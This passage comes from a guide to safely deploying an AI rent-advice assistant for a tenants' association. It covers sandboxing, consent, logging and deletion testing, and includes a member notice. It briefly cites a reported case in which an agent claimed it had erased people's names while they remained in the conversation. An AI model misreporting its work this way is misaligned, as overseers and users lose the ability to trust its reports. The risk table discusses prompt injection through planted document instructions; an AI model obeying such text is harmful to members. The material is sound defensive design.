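Trials are much worse at finding rare disclosures. If one session in 1,000 leaked a document, a trial of 300 sessions would have only a 26% chance of revealing a leak. For that kind of harm, the trial can only check that the limits outside the model are in place.

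When a stopping condition is met, the association's secretary, any adviser and anyone in the research group should be able to stop new sessions and forum posts without asking permission. Members should then see the advisers' telephone number. The group should find the cause and test the repair at the previous stage, because patching the live service would mean testing the repair on members. The group should also take a precaution that Tessa lacked and retest the assistant on the 300 questions whenever it gets a new model, tool or sentence template, even if the provider describes the change as minor.

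Official guidance supports most of these steps but leaves operators to choose the numbers. The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations make somebody responsible for switching off a system that behaves outside its intended use, give users a way to report problems and contest outcomes, and tell affected communities about incidents. Shapira and colleagues note that NIST announced an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, prioritising identity, authorisation and security. In December 2025, OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which lists risks including poisoned memory and people's misplaced trust in agents.

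### Consent, logs and deletion

*GroupGPT* (2026) cites research showing that users routinely overshare personal details with chatbots, and that companies may train models on users' messages without their knowing how to opt out. The group should choose a provider that agrees not to train on members' text, and find out how long the provider keeps it. The upload page can remind members to cover up anything their question doesn't require.

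Consent is only real if members can refuse without being disadvantaged, so a member who doesn't want to use the assistant should get the same help from an adviser, without a longer wait. A New York City proposal from October 2026 would set a similar rule for businesses, requiring them to disclose automated customer service and let customers speak to a person (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Companies would also have to connect customers to a person quickly when a chatbot can't do what they ask (Gold, 2026, *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*).

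As with forum posts, a member's consent doesn't cover other people mentioned in her documents, such as a landlord whose bank details appear in the lease. A doctor's letter also contains health data, which many privacy laws protect more strictly. Before the limited-membership stage begins, the university's data protection officer and ethics committee should settle how the group may handle such documents.

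Even a log without content can reveal private information. For example, if it shows that someone opened the eviction page three times at two in the morning, a reader could infer that she may be facing eviction. The technical log should therefore use random session numbers, and the group should keep the list that connects them to members in a separate place that only two named people can open. The group can delete both after 30 days.

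Review copies are more sensitive because they contain what members wrote. Advisers need the question, the answer and the passages the answer quotes, but rarely the whole lease. No model should be able to read these copies, or they would become the shared memory that the group decided not to build. A "report this answer" button lets a member who didn't agree to routine review create the same kind of copy. The software shows her what it will save and lets her remove parts of it. The button has to be available during the session, because the conversation disappears afterwards.

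The software itself must handle deletion, and that function needs its own test. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent removed people's names from its memory files and said the record was gone, though the names were still in the current conversation. To test deletion, the tenants' group can upload an invented lease with an unusual surname, delete it, and search the file store, conversations, review copies, logs and backups for that name. The group cannot access the provider's copy, so it should tell members how long the provider keeps it.

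A system with long-term memory would need a harder test, since it might have stored the same fact in different words. *MemSecBench* (2026) checks whether a repair removes a harmful memory and whether it keeps the useful ones, because an operator could pass the first check by erasing everything.

### The assistant as a whole

| Harm | Safeguard | Guarantee or measured rate | Assumption | Remaining risk |
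|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script reads another member's lease | A gVisor container with only this session's files | Guarantee | gVisor has no exploitable flaw; the software supplies the right folder | The script can read everything the member uploaded |
| A script sends documents out | No network for Python or the document reader | Guarantee | The container has no overlooked connection | Results return to the agent loop |
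| Someone steals the forum token | The posting service holds it outside the sandbox and the context window | Guarantee | No setting or error message repeats it | A deceived model can still request a post |
| A planted instruction publishes private text | A fixed menu and sentence templates | Guarantee | No bugs; no template has a free-text blank | Amounts, dates and verdicts can be false or revealing |
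| A planted instruction distorts a private answer | A resistant model that receives documents marked as untrusted | Measured rate | Real attacks resemble the tested ones; the model hasn't changed | Some members receive misleading answers |
| An answer gives the wrong rent cap | Comparison with a figure that a person has checked | Guarantee | The figure is right; the software finds every cap in the answer | Bad reasoning from the right cap |
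| Other legal advice is wrong | Prepared questions and adviser reviews | Measured rate | Members' questions resemble the tested ones | Members may act before an adviser sees the answer |
| A post harms the member or her neighbours | Approval by the member, and by an adviser for verdicts | Guarantee that the approvals exist; their quality is a measured rate | The login identifies the right person | Both may approve a mistake |
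| One member's material reaches another's session | A new container and conversation each time; no shared memory | Guarantee | Deletion works; every route to a file checks the session | The group's own changes affect everyone |
| The provider keeps or exposes members' text | A contract and a short retention period | Neither, since it depends on a promise | The provider keeps its promise | The group can't check |

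The guarantees mostly cover where data can go, while assurance about the quality of the advice comes almost entirely from measured rates and from people. The notice members read before uploading anything therefore has to state when to call an adviser. The association should try the notice on five members who haven't seen the assistant and ask each what they'd do if the assistant told them to withhold rent. If anyone says they'd withhold it, the notice needs rewriting.

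### The notice members see

This version is for the limited-membership stage. The association fills in the brackets.

> You're about to use a rent assistant that [university group] is testing with the tenants' association. It's a computer program, and it can be wrong even when it sounds certain.
>
> Please speak to an adviser before you hold back rent, give notice, sign anything or let a deadline pass. Call [number] between [hours]. You'll get the same help if you skip the assistant and go straight to an adviser.
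>
> Upload only what your question needs. Cover up bank details, health information and other people's names if you can. We delete your documents and the conversation from our server when you leave, or after 30 minutes without activity. The company that runs the language model, [provider], also receives the text and may keep it for [number] days.
>
> During this trial, an adviser reads every question and answer to look for mistakes. We keep copies of the questions and answers, and a record of when the assistant was used, for 30 days.
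>
> Nothing goes on the forum unless you approve the exact words. If a post says whether something is lawful, an adviser checks it too. Other people can copy a post once it's up, and taking it down won't remove their copies.
>
> If an answer looks wrong, or you see someone else's information, press "Report" or call us. We'll reply within one working day. To see or delete what we hold about you, write to [address]. You can stop using the assistant at any time.
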